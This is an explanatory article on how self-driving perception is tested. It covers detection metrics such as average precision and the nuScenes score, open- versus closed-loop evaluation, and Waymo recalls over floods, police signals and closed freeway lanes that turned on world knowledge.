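# Testing self-driving perception when the right response depends on world knowledge

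## What does a test of a driving system consist of?

A self-driving system steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle using cameras and usually radar, satellite positioning and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as "cyclist ahead, kerb on the right, red light". Engineers commonly test it by comparing that description with labels people have given the same images. This works when the labels are enough to determine what the car should do, but often the right response also depends on world knowledge, which is what a person knows about objects, people, rules and consequences that is not visible in the scene.

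A driving test has to specify what the car should do and whether other responses would also be acceptable. Suppose a worker in a high-visibility vest stands at the edge of the lane at a junction beside roadworks, holding up an octagonal STOP paddle, while the traffic light behind them is green. An image benchmark built on this frame would contain three questions, each with one stored label: the figure is a person, the object in the hand is a stop sign, and the light is green. A system that returns those labels gets full marks, but the labels don't specify how the car should respond, and two of them (stop sign, green light) imply opposite actions. Nearly every driver would stop. Stopping three metres or ten metres short of the worker would be fine, and with a lorry close behind, a gentle stop a little further on may be better than a hard one.

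Some of the missing knowledge is written down. *Flagger Control* (2026), from California's transport department (Caltrans), sets out the signals flaggers use. To stop traffic, the flagger faces it, holds out the STOP side of the paddle at arm's length and raises the palm of the free hand. The other side reads SLOW and has two uses. Flaggers show it while waving stopped drivers on with the free hand, and they also show it to warn moving drivers to slow down, when they may turn the palm down. Even a detector that reads the paddle perfectly cannot tell "go" from "slow down" by the word alone.

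The written rules also have gaps. In Washington State, a flagger's directions at a junction must not conflict with the traffic lights, so the crew has to switch the lights off or set them flashing, except in an emergency (Washington State Legislature, 2011). If a car there meets a STOP paddle under a green light, either there is an emergency or the crew 
probably failed to change the lights. The provision binds the crew, and the driver still has to work out how to respond. Sweden ranks conflicting signals. According to ikorkort.nu, a site for learner drivers, a police officer's signal takes priority over the traffic lights, and road workers with a red flag are among the other people who may direct traffic. California allows flags only in emergencies, so the object a car has to look for also varies by place.

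### From sensor data to a trajectory

Developers have traditionally divided the driving task among a chain of modules, which Lou, Deng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The perception module detects the objects around the car, and the prediction module estimates where they will move. The planning module chooses a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. The control module converts that trajectory into steering angle and braking force.

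In the roadworks scene, perception might report a pedestrian twenty metres ahead, an octagonal sign and a green light. Prediction adds that the pedestrian is standing still. With a green light and a clear lane, the planner has no reason to stop unless engineers designed the interface to also report that the pedestrian is holding the sign and pointing it at the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such interfaces brittle because engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning, while the planner works from a simplified picture that has lost information the sensors recorded.

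It can be hard to tell which part of this chain failed. In June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, approved a recall (a formal safety correction filed with a regulator, often a software update) of 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to the company's filing, quoted in Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, which is a perception error, "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error. A test of perception alone would not have detected a planning error.

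End-to-end models merge these steps into a single learned system that maps sensor data to a trajectory, or directly to steering and braking. Developers train the whole system towards the final driving behaviour. Guan and colleagues stress that current end-to-end models often keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye view of the road or a set of detected objects. They are still end-to-end because training ties this structure to the driving output. These models can be harder to test than modular systems because they may produce little besides the trajectory, with no list of objects for a tester to check. If the model stops in front of the worker, the tester cannot tell from the trajectory whether it stopped because of the paddle, the person near the lane, or the brake lights of the car in front.

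### The situations, the oracle and the pass mark

A test of any system needs situations to present, a test oracle and a pass mark. The test oracle determines whether a response passes, and it can be a stored answer, a rule, a person or another model.

Test situations are harder to supply for driving than for an image benchmark, whose makers collect a fixed set of pictures that everyone uses. The worker under the green light is a long-tail scenario, one of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur regularly. It has endless variants, such as dusk, rain, a paddle half hidden by a van, or a worker who has lowered the paddle to answer a phone. A car can pass every variant anyone thought to test and still fail on another.

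In an image benchmark, the oracle is a reference answer, the label stored with the picture, and a program compares it with the system's answer. A correct driving response may be "stop somewhere between three and ten metres short, then go when the paddle turns and the worker waves", and engineers cannot write such an answer in advance for every scene a car may meet. Instead, they typically use a recording of what one human driver did, a few general rules or a person's judgement. A test using any of these can fail a good response or pass a bad one.

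Most research benchmarks have no pass mark, and a new model counts as progress if it beats the previous one. Permission to drive on public roads requires a threshold that also covers situations nobody listed. The first global rules for driverless systems, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, set a qualitative threshold. The manufacturer must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The evidence is to come from virtual, track and real-world testing and be presented in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

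When engineers put a number on "unreasonable", it is hard to verify by testing. Lou and colleagues discuss a target of at most one catastrophic failure in ten million hours of driving, which takes at least ten million hours on the road to verify. Verifying it with 95% confidence takes about three times as long, without a single failure. Only 8% of the developers they surveyed had done more than 100,000 kilometres of road testing, which is 2,000 hours at an average of 50 km/h.

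### Who is driving, and under what conditions

The same response to the paddle can be a failure in one car and tolerable in another, depending on who is responsible for driving. The usual scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document by a body that sets engineering standards. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task. Two levels matter most here:

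- Level 2, or supervised driver assistance: the system steers and brakes while a human driver must watch and remains responsible.
- Level 4, or driverless operation: no human driver is responsible for watching the road.

Level 3 lies between them. The system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it requests this. If a Level 2 car fails to respond to the paddle and the driver brakes in time, the car and driver together have passed. A Level 4 car has no such driver, so it must respond correctly by itself or get remote assistance, in which a person outside the vehicle supplies information the car requests or suggests an action without steering it. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports that the 2021 revision of the scale added terms for this kind of support.

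Developers also limit the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as certain types of road, speeds, weather, hours and areas. These conditions are called the operational design domain. Limiting them makes testing more manageable, because a taxi service confined to a desert city doesn't need to be tested in snow. Roadworks are harder to exclude because they appear overnight, often without notice to anyone outside the road authority. A car can only stay out of them if it recognises them, which is the ability being tested. After the first construction-zone incidents in April 2026, Waymo narrowed the domain by restricting freeway driving in the affected situations while it worked on a fix. Even so, seven more of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

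### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test uses sensor data recorded while a person drove through the junction and stopped for the worker. The model receives the recording and outputs a trajectory, and a program measures how far this is from the path the human took. The next frame is the same whatever the model outputs. In a closed-loop test, on the road or in simulation, the system's actions change what it encounters next. If the car creeps towards the worker, the worker may step back, shout or wave it on.

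Open-loop tests cost little to run and are repeatable, which makes them very useful for comparing many versions of a model. But *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they cannot measure how small errors accumulate, how other road users react or whether the car recovers from a mistake. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) argues for closed-loop testing on the same grounds and adds that, for safety reasons, it has to be done in simulation. That is true for most research models, but companies also test on public roads, normally with a person ready to intervene.

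How far the two kinds of test disagree is an empirical matter. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for models that had taken both. Their closed-loop measure was the Driving Score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. For a single route it is

Driving Score = route completion (%) × p₁ × p₂ × …

with one factor p for every infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

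For seven models, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between open-loop error and closed-loop Driving Score, where −1 would mean that models with smaller errors always scored higher. Recalculating from the seven pairs of values they print gives about −0.14. With so few models, neither figure can be distinguished from no relationship. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73, but the second-worst Driving Score, 37.72, while Hydra-NeXt had the best Driving Score, 65.89, with a larger error of 0.92. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Li and co-workers, in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration, and so could not see a worker, a paddle or a light, matched the best open-loop results on a widely used dataset.

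Better measures make open-loop tests more informative. NAVSIM, a benchmark that also works from recordings, doesn't measure distance from the human's path. It checks whether the car's planned next four seconds would avoid a collision, stay within the drivable area and make progress. Across eight models, its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed loop, which Wang and colleagues attribute to cautious driving, since this lowers scores on Bench2Drive but mostly not on NAVSIM. The 0.90 is only weak evidence about performance on real roads, because it covers just eight models, the figures come from other people's papers, and both benchmarks run on computers.

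A closed-loop test with a bad oracle can also reward the wrong behavior. Suppose a simulator's designers add the worker as an ordinary pedestrian and attach no rule to the paddle. A car that drives past under the green light without touching anyone scores 100. A car that obeys the paddle and waits can be penalized for driving too slowly. Under one of the two scoring protocols in use, that penalty multiplies its score by 0.70, which reduces it to 70.

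### How developers tested around 2021

The study by Lou and colleagues describes industrial practice when modular systems dominated, and is now dated. They interviewed ten developers from ten companies, then sent out 1,978 questionnaires and received 100 complete replies. Of the respondents, 69% worked on modular systems and 31% on end-to-end models. The survey doesn't represent industry alone, since 54% of the respondents worked at universities or research institutes.

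Simulation was the most common method, used by 87%, while 57% used real-world testing, some of it on closed tracks. Two interviewees said that setting up and running the scenarios on a track took two weeks to a month. The scenarios came from everyday driving experience, public datasets, traffic law and accident reports. Road tests kept revealing problems that the planned scenarios had missed. For example, one developer said his team had trouble detecting lane lines at sunset on California highways.

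The common measure for tests on public roads was the distance driven per disengagement, or human intervention. Waymo reported about 48,000 kilometres per disengagement in California for 2020. The test oracle here is the person in the driver's seat, who decides during the drive whether the car's response is good enough, with no stored answer to check that decision against.

About half of the respondents (52%) also ran unit tests, which in this field meant testing the perception models separately. They fed in images and lidar data and scored the output on accuracy, precision, recall and the overlap between detected and labelled boxes. Some also checked that lane markings found in one video frame agreed with those in the next. All these measures assess how well the models describe the scene. Respondents tested the car's response to the scene in simulation and on the road.

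## What do object-detection scores measure, and what do they miss?

An object-detection score measures how closely a perception system's list of objects matches the labels people gave the same sensor data. A widely used version comes from nuScenes (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a public dataset of driving in Boston and Singapore. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, in which annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects at half-second intervals. The detection test covers ten classes of object, including cars, pedestrians, bicycles and traffic cones. For every object it finds, a system must output a box, a class, a velocity, a confidence value and an attribute such as sitting or standing.

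### From matched boxes to average precision

To score a detector, a program tries to pair each detected box with a labelled one. In nuScenes, two boxes can form a pair if they have the same class and their centres lie close enough together on the ground. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, defines the possible outcomes:

- True positive (TP): a detected object matches a labelled object.
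- False positive (FP): a detected object matches no labelled object.
- False negative (FN): a labelled object has no matching detection.

Two ratios follow from these counts:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. (This recall has nothing to do with a vehicle recall.)

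Suppose there are four pedestrians at the roadworks junction. The worker with the STOP paddle has stepped into the car's lane, two people are on the pavement, and one is behind a fence. Detector A reports four pedestrians. Three match labels and the fourth is a signpost, so precision and recall are both 3/4.

Both ratios change with the confidence a detection needs in order to count. A strict threshold removes false alarms but also discards some real pedestrians. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a threshold by combining all of them. The program sorts the detections by confidence, works down the list, and plots precision against recall. AP is the area under that curve. If detector A's list runs hit, hit, false alarm, hit, then precision is 1 at the first two hits and 3/4 at the third. Each hit adds a quarter to recall, and the fourth pedestrian never appears, so

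AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 ≈ 0.69

The nuScenes version of average precision ignores the parts of the precision-recall curve where precision or recall is below 10% and rescales the rest. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this score over all classes and, in nuScenes, over four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres).

Suppose the pedestrian that detector A missed is the worker in the lane. Detector B finds the worker but misses the person behind the fence. Its list is also hit, hit, false alarm, hit, so both detectors have an AP of 0.69. A car that relies on detector A may strike the worker, while detector B's mistake doesn't affect the drive. Testing on more frames doesn't separate their scores if A tends to miss people in the car's path and B tends to miss people well away from it.

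### The nuScenes detection score

Average precision also ignores how accurate a box is once it has matched. Caesar and colleagues therefore combined mAP with five errors, which they measure only on detections within two metres of a labelled object:

- position, in metres between the two centres
- size, as one minus the overlap of the boxes after aligning them
- orientation, in radians
- velocity, in metres per second
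- attribute, as the share of wrong attributes.

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) is

NDS = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over the five errors) / 10

Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.15. Subtracting each error from 1 gives 0.70, 0.75, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, which add up to 3.70. Five times the mAP is 3.00, so the score is (3.00 + 3.70) / 10 = 0.67.

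The formula caps each error at 1 because errors in position, orientation and velocity can exceed 1, which would make a term negative. The cap affected MonoDIS, a camera-based detector in the 2019 results. Its mAP of 0.304 was almost identical to the 0.305 of PointPillars, which uses lidar, but its NDS was 0.384 against 0.453. Nearly the whole gap comes from velocity. MonoDIS had an average velocity error of 1.55 m/s and scored 0 on that term, while PointPillars had an error of 0.32 m/s and scored 0.68.

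The weights are a convention, under which a position error of one metre, a heading error of 57 degrees and a velocity error of one metre per second each lower a detector's score by a tenth of a point. No term depends on whether an object is in the car's path, so detectors A and B still tie if their boxes are equally accurate. The words on the worker's paddle don't affect the score either.

### What counts as a correct detection?

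Two teams can correctly score the same detector and get different results, because what counts as a true positive depends on choices that the final score doesn't show. Hoss's checklist sets out these choices so that testers can document them.

The labelling policy determines which objects a detection test counts. nuScenes annotators label an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. A distant pedestrian who is visible in the camera image but has no such point gets no label, so if a camera-based detector finds this person, the test counts the detection as a false positive.

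Testers also have to decide how to score occluded objects. Suppose a lorry hides a cyclist from the car, and the system misses the cyclist but the labels include them. The tester can count a false negative or leave the cyclist out of the score. Counting it is reasonable if the system should remember a cyclist it detected a moment earlier, or if its radar signals can pass underneath the lorry. The tester might instead leave the cyclist out because the planner already allows for someone emerging from behind any lorry.

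Testers also limit the area they score. The nuScenes tracking test, which measures how well a system follows objects from frame to frame, ignores bicycles in racks and anything more than 40 to 50 metres away, depending on its class. A car at 50 km/h covers 40 metres in 2.9 seconds. Hoss warns that a pedestrian outside the tested area may be running towards the junction.

Changing only the matching distance can turn an error into a correct detection. Suppose a lorry is ten metres long and the detector finds only the rear four metres. The centre of the labelled box is five metres from the lorry's rear and the centre of the detected box is two metres from it, so the centres are three metres apart. With a limit of two metres, the program counts a false negative, as if the lorry had been missed, and a false positive, as if the detected box were a vehicle that wasn't there. With a limit of four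 metres, it counts the same output as a true positive. The position of the lorry's rear is what matters most for a car driving behind it, and the detector got that right.

Some benchmarks match boxes by overlap instead, dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. KITTI, an older driving benchmark, requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles. If a pedestrian's footprint is 60 by 60 centimetres and a detector places it 30 centimetres too far away, the overlap is 0.33 and the match fails. The same error with a car 4.5 metres long leaves an overlap of 0.88, which passes. Caesar and colleagues found that replacing overlap with a two-metre limit on the distance between box centres changed how detectors ranked, moving MonoDIS ahead of both lidar-based detectors on bicycles.

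Detection scores often exclude the detector's computing time, because testers date each detection back to the moment when the sensors recorded the data. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres during a delay of 0.3 seconds. In *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025), added delay lowered the driving score on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, while mAP stayed at 100.0.

Smaller scoring rules also change the counts. If a detector reports one pedestrian twice, the second box is a false positive under one-to-one matching but not if the test allows several detections per label. A pedestrian detected as a cyclist can count as a true positive with the wrong class, or as one false positive and one false negative. Class errors can matter a great deal on the road. Before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe in 2018, the car's software kept changing its classification of the woman it hit.

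Hoss accepts that early research doesn't need to document all this fully, because it is meant to give developers feedback. When a company uses the counts as evidence that a car is safe enough for public roads, its claim depends on these choices, so others need to be able to check them.

### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

One way to break the tie between detectors A and B is to ask how each error would change the car's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) turned this idea into a score in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network on the recorded paths of vehicles in nuScenes to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it and a map. The network divides the ground into 30-centimetre squares and estimates the probability that the car will be in each one, at quarter-second intervals over roughly the next four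 seconds.

The network makes this prediction once from the labelled objects and once from the detector's output. If P is the first set of probabilities and Q the second, the difference at each time step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

D(P, Q) = the sum over all squares of P × ln(P / Q)

Adding this up over the time steps gives the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which is zero for a perfect detector.

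A simplified version of the divergence, with one time step and two possible places, gives detectors A and B different scores. Suppose that with all four pedestrians in view, the network gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping short of the worker and 0.1 to driving on. With detector A, which misses the worker, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. With detector B, which misses the person behind the fence, the probabilities might become 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence would be about 0.002.

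Philion and colleagues tested PKL on real scenes by deleting five vehicles from each, chosen by distance or by speed. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same regardless of which were deleted. They also showed people pairs of faulty detections that PKL and NDS ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, people's choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This support is weaker than it looks, because the respondents were online workers and some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. One wrote that the car had run into an object, when the picture only contained a wrong box.

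The score also depends on the planner used to compute it. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) cautions that results from this kind of measure are comparable only if they come from the same planner. Philion and colleagues' planner receives boxes and a map of crossings, pavements and car parks, but no traffic lights or signs. So in the roadworks scene, PKL doesn't change if a detector finds the worker but fails to read the word STOP on the paddle.

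Other measures use geometry or physics and don't need a complete planner. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented in 2020, identifies the zone where a collision is possible and penalises failures to detect objects there, taking into account how long detection took. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how much effort each error would require from a car trying to avoid a collision.

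The direction of a position error matters too. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a measure that penalises boxes placed too far from the car but not boxes placed too close. If the near side of a van is ten metres ahead, a detector that puts it at eight metres is not penalised. One that puts it at twelve scores 10/12, or 0.83, even if its box still covers the whole van in the camera view. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* shows the same problem with mAP. When the experimenters moved nearby objects farther away, mAP was still 83.3, but a version that takes planning into account fell to 24.7, and the driving score also fell.

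### Do better detection scores lead to better driving?

These examples show that a detection score can mislead, but not how often it does so in practice. The best evidence on that is more favourable to the standard scores than their critics might expect. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put each of 16 lidar-based detectors into the same simulated car and left the rest of the software unchanged. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. The team then calculated how strongly each detection measure correlated with the Driving Score and with the number of collisions. They dropped the minus signs, so a value of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship in either direction.

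| Measure | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average difference between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Difference between the end points of planned paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based measures, shown in the rows on planned paths, did worse than plain average precision. This is evidence against relying on such measures alone, although Schreier and colleagues compared distances between paths and did not test PKL itself. Weighting average precision by each object's closeness raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the Driving Score, because the weighting favours overly cautious driving that completes less of the route.

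The order of the rows is less certain than it looks. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.852 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other value in the Driving Score column. Half of the detectors were copies saved midway through training, which Schreier and colleagues included to get more variation. A wide spread between good and bad detectors tends to raise correlations, but two nearly equal detectors are much harder to rank.

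The simulator also gave the car the state of the traffic lights and the position of its lane, which matters more for the case of the worker under the green light. The detector only had to find other road users. In such a test, a good list of objects determines most of what the car should do, so we should expect a high correlation. That correlation may not hold where the right response depends on what an object means.

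Liao and colleagues report correlations with the collision rate in simulation from their earlier study, *USC* (2022): 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for a score that averages NDS with their own safety measure. Because they designed the winning score themselves, an independent repetition would be valuable. In their 2026 paper, they retrained SparseDrive, an end-to-end model, to pay more attention to the side of each object that faces the car. Averaged over ten training runs, NDS got slightly worse, dropping from 52.4% to 51.5%, while the share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. The model planned these paths from nuScenes recordings, so this was an open-loop test.

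The newest study, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), varies the planner as well as the detector. It tests three published detectors, each in its original form and adapted to the vehicle it will run on, with two planners, PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner. The planners use the detections to drive for 16 seconds in closed loop, from starting points one second apart on mapped lanes in three regions. A drive succeeds if the car causes no collision, stays on the road, breaks no rule and doesn't stall. The study computes mAP for vehicles on frames from the same drives, so the detection scores and driving results cover the same situations.

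For comparison, both planners also received the true objects within the cameras' view. PDM-Closed then succeeded in 89.7% of the drives and Diffusion Planner in only 56.8%. Better detection is unlikely to help much with Diffusion Planner's other 43.2%, since those drives failed even with a correct list of objects. Adapting the detectors helped PDM-Closed with all three detectors, mainly by preventing collisions, but helped Diffusion Planner with only two. How much a better detector improves driving therefore depends on the planner. Schreier and colleagues could not measure this because their study used a single planner.

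### Why developers keep detection scores

Like other open-loop tests, detection scoring is quick to run and repeatable. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute the detection scores for one model and three days to drive it through the simulated routes. A team that trains several versions a week can score all of them and test only the most promising ones in the simulator.

Detection scores also help engineers locate faults, and the separate parts are more useful for this than the total. PointPillars had an average precision of 59.7% for pedestrians but 1.1% for bicycles, whose thin frames return few lidar points. MonoDIS, which uses camera images, reached 24.5% on bicycles. An engineer can tell from those figures which sensor to improve or add. In another experiment, Caesar and colleagues gave PointPillars ten successive lidar sweeps instead of one, and its velocity error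 fell from 1.21 to 0.30 m/s. Engineers counting collisions would have taken far longer to discover that the detector was estimating speed from a single sweep.

The same separation helps engineers investigate failures on the road. In its filing on the construction-zone recall, Waymo did not specify how much perception and planning had each contributed. With labelled recordings of such drives, engineers can check whether the perception module reported the cones and barriers. If it did, and the car still drove between them, they need to look for the fault in how the system interpreted those objects.

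## What must a car know that its sensors do not show?

A camera can record a row of cones across a freeway lane, but the image does not show that the cones close the lane. A driver knows that from world knowledge. This knowledge is roughly of four kinds: the physical consequences of an action, what an object is for, who has authority on the road, and what people are about to do. Most of the public record on failures caused by missing knowledge concerns Waymo, because it runs thousands of driverless taxis and has to report every recall to the regulator. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Tesla and Zoox have yet to match Waymo's scale, so we can't tell from the record whether their cars would do better.

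### Physical consequences: the San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The water swept the car into a creek, according to the San Francisco news site SFist, citing CNBC. It was the second recent case of a Waymo struggling with floodwater in the city, according to a news story quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*.

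Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, practically the whole fleet. The filing defines the defect narrowly: on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable.

Waymo had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This made cars less likely to encounter deep water but didn't change what they would do there. Waymo wrote that it was still developing the final remedy. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to describe that remedy in an amended report.

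The sensors could record the rain and the surface of the water, but the software had to infer how deep the water was and what water that deep does to a car. If no water leaks in, a 2.2-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres floats once the water is about 28 centimetres above its floor, because it then displaces 2.2 tonnes of water. A current can push it off the road before that, as the tyres lose their grip. Drivers judge depth from clues such as a kerb that has disappeared or a dip they remember in the road, and they may also have heard the forecast. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day and that the airport received 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain.

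The opposite error is to stop for water that any car could cross. SFist links to a video on Reddit as evidence that earlier Waymo cars stopped dead in traffic for small puddles, and suggests that the later behaviour was an overcorrection. A single video is thin evidence, and the overcorrection is SFist's guess. But the two errors do pull against each other. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

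p × (cost of driving into deep water) > (1 − p) × (cost of stopping for nothing)

If driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is deep exceeds 1/501, or about 0.2%. On a fast road, a needless stop may cause a rear-end collision. If that makes the stop ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2%. This trade-off might explain why the defect was confined to faster roads, though Waymo gives no cause in the filing.

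A detection test would not have exposed the gap, since the car did detect the water. A better test would pair shallow and deep water that look similar, at several speed limits, and require the car to cross the shallow water and stop before the deep water. If the test included only floods, a car that stops for every puddle would pass. Waymo's own research dataset of rare situations, *WOD-E2E* (2025), sorts drives into eleven categories, including construction, cyclists and debris, but none is named for flooding or weather. Floods could still be among the drives labelled "Spotlight" or "Others", but scores by category wouldn't show how a model handles them.

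### What an object is for

Leilani Gilpin, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, uses a lorry carrying traffic lights as an example of a scene that calls for common sense. In her slides, *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, she reasons that the lights are not signals to obey because they are on top of the lorry, unlit, and moving at the same speed as it. Gilpin presents this as a realistic test case, not an actual accident. A stop sign printed on a billboard would pose the same problem. In both scenes, a detector can name the object correctly and score a true positive even though the car brakes for something it should ignore.

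In a confirmed road case of a related mistake, two Waymo cars hit a truck that was being towed in Phoenix, and Waymo recalled its software in 2024. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes the fault as potentially inaccurate prediction of a towed vehicle's movement. The truck was in plain view, but the software had to infer that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck pulls it, whichever way its own front is pointing.

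Tests for both mistakes need to keep the object the same and change its role. A tester can show the same traffic light on a pole and on a moving lorry, and the same pickup driving and being towed at an angle. The car passes if it responds differently to the two roles. The towed pickup test has to run long enough for a wrong prediction to lead the car into the pickup's path.

### Authority: police, flaggers and closed roads

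On 8 May 2026 a Waymo reached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary of the company's filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop and it stopped. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. A crash report on a third-party site, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably describes the same collision, which took place in Austin at 8 mph with no reported injuries.

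The car had to infer that an order to stop remains in force until the officer withdraws it, even when the officer is out of sight. A test on single images could not have exposed this gap, because the last image before the car moved showed an apparently clear junction. The test has to be a sequence in which a bus or lorry hides the officer for several seconds, and the car passes only if it is still waiting when the officer reappears. Waymo completed a software update for the problem on 6 November. Its cars already responded to police in some situations before then. In another crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, from Los Angeles in January 2026, a Waymo with a green light slowed to yield to an officer standing partly in the road.

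Police can also give an order by the way they drive. California's highway police slow traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves across all the lanes so that nobody passes. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but seeing police swerve in front of him with their lights on was enough to make him slow down and stay behind. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 a Waymo tried to pass a rolling roadblock and drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. The patrol car and the free space beside it were both visible, and an ordinary slow vehicle would have been safe to overtake. As with the worker's paddle, a simulated test would reward driving past unless its designers add a rule that passing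 the patrol car is a failure.

Closed freeway lanes have caused Waymo the most trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's filing on the construction-zone recall, lists six events in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. It also lists seven cars that drove between cones in the San Francisco Bay Area in May. A passenger in one of the seven told The Washington Times (2026) that it was going at 70 mph towards what he and his fiancee thought were trucks and police.

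By 29 June all of Waymo's driverless cars had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. Eight more closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. On 19 November it filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, while still working on the remedy.

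In the spring incidents, a sign or a line of cones was visible, and the car had to infer that the road beyond was closed even though it was physically open. A useful test would vary how the road is closed, with a sign alone, cones with wide gaps, or a police car across the ramp. It should also put a hazard in the open lane, such as traffic braking hard, so that the car has to choose between avoiding the hazard and staying out of the closed lane.

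A street can be off limits before anyone has put out a sign. In Los Angeles, a Waymo drove through a junction where police were arresting suspects after chasing a stolen vehicle. The police department said in a statement that officers had not yet blocked off traffic and did so afterwards, according to an ABC News report carried by the radio station WUTQ. A driver would have to infer from the police cars and officers that they should keep away. A test for this would stage a police operation without tape or cones, and a car would pass if it stopped well short or turned away.

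### What people are about to do

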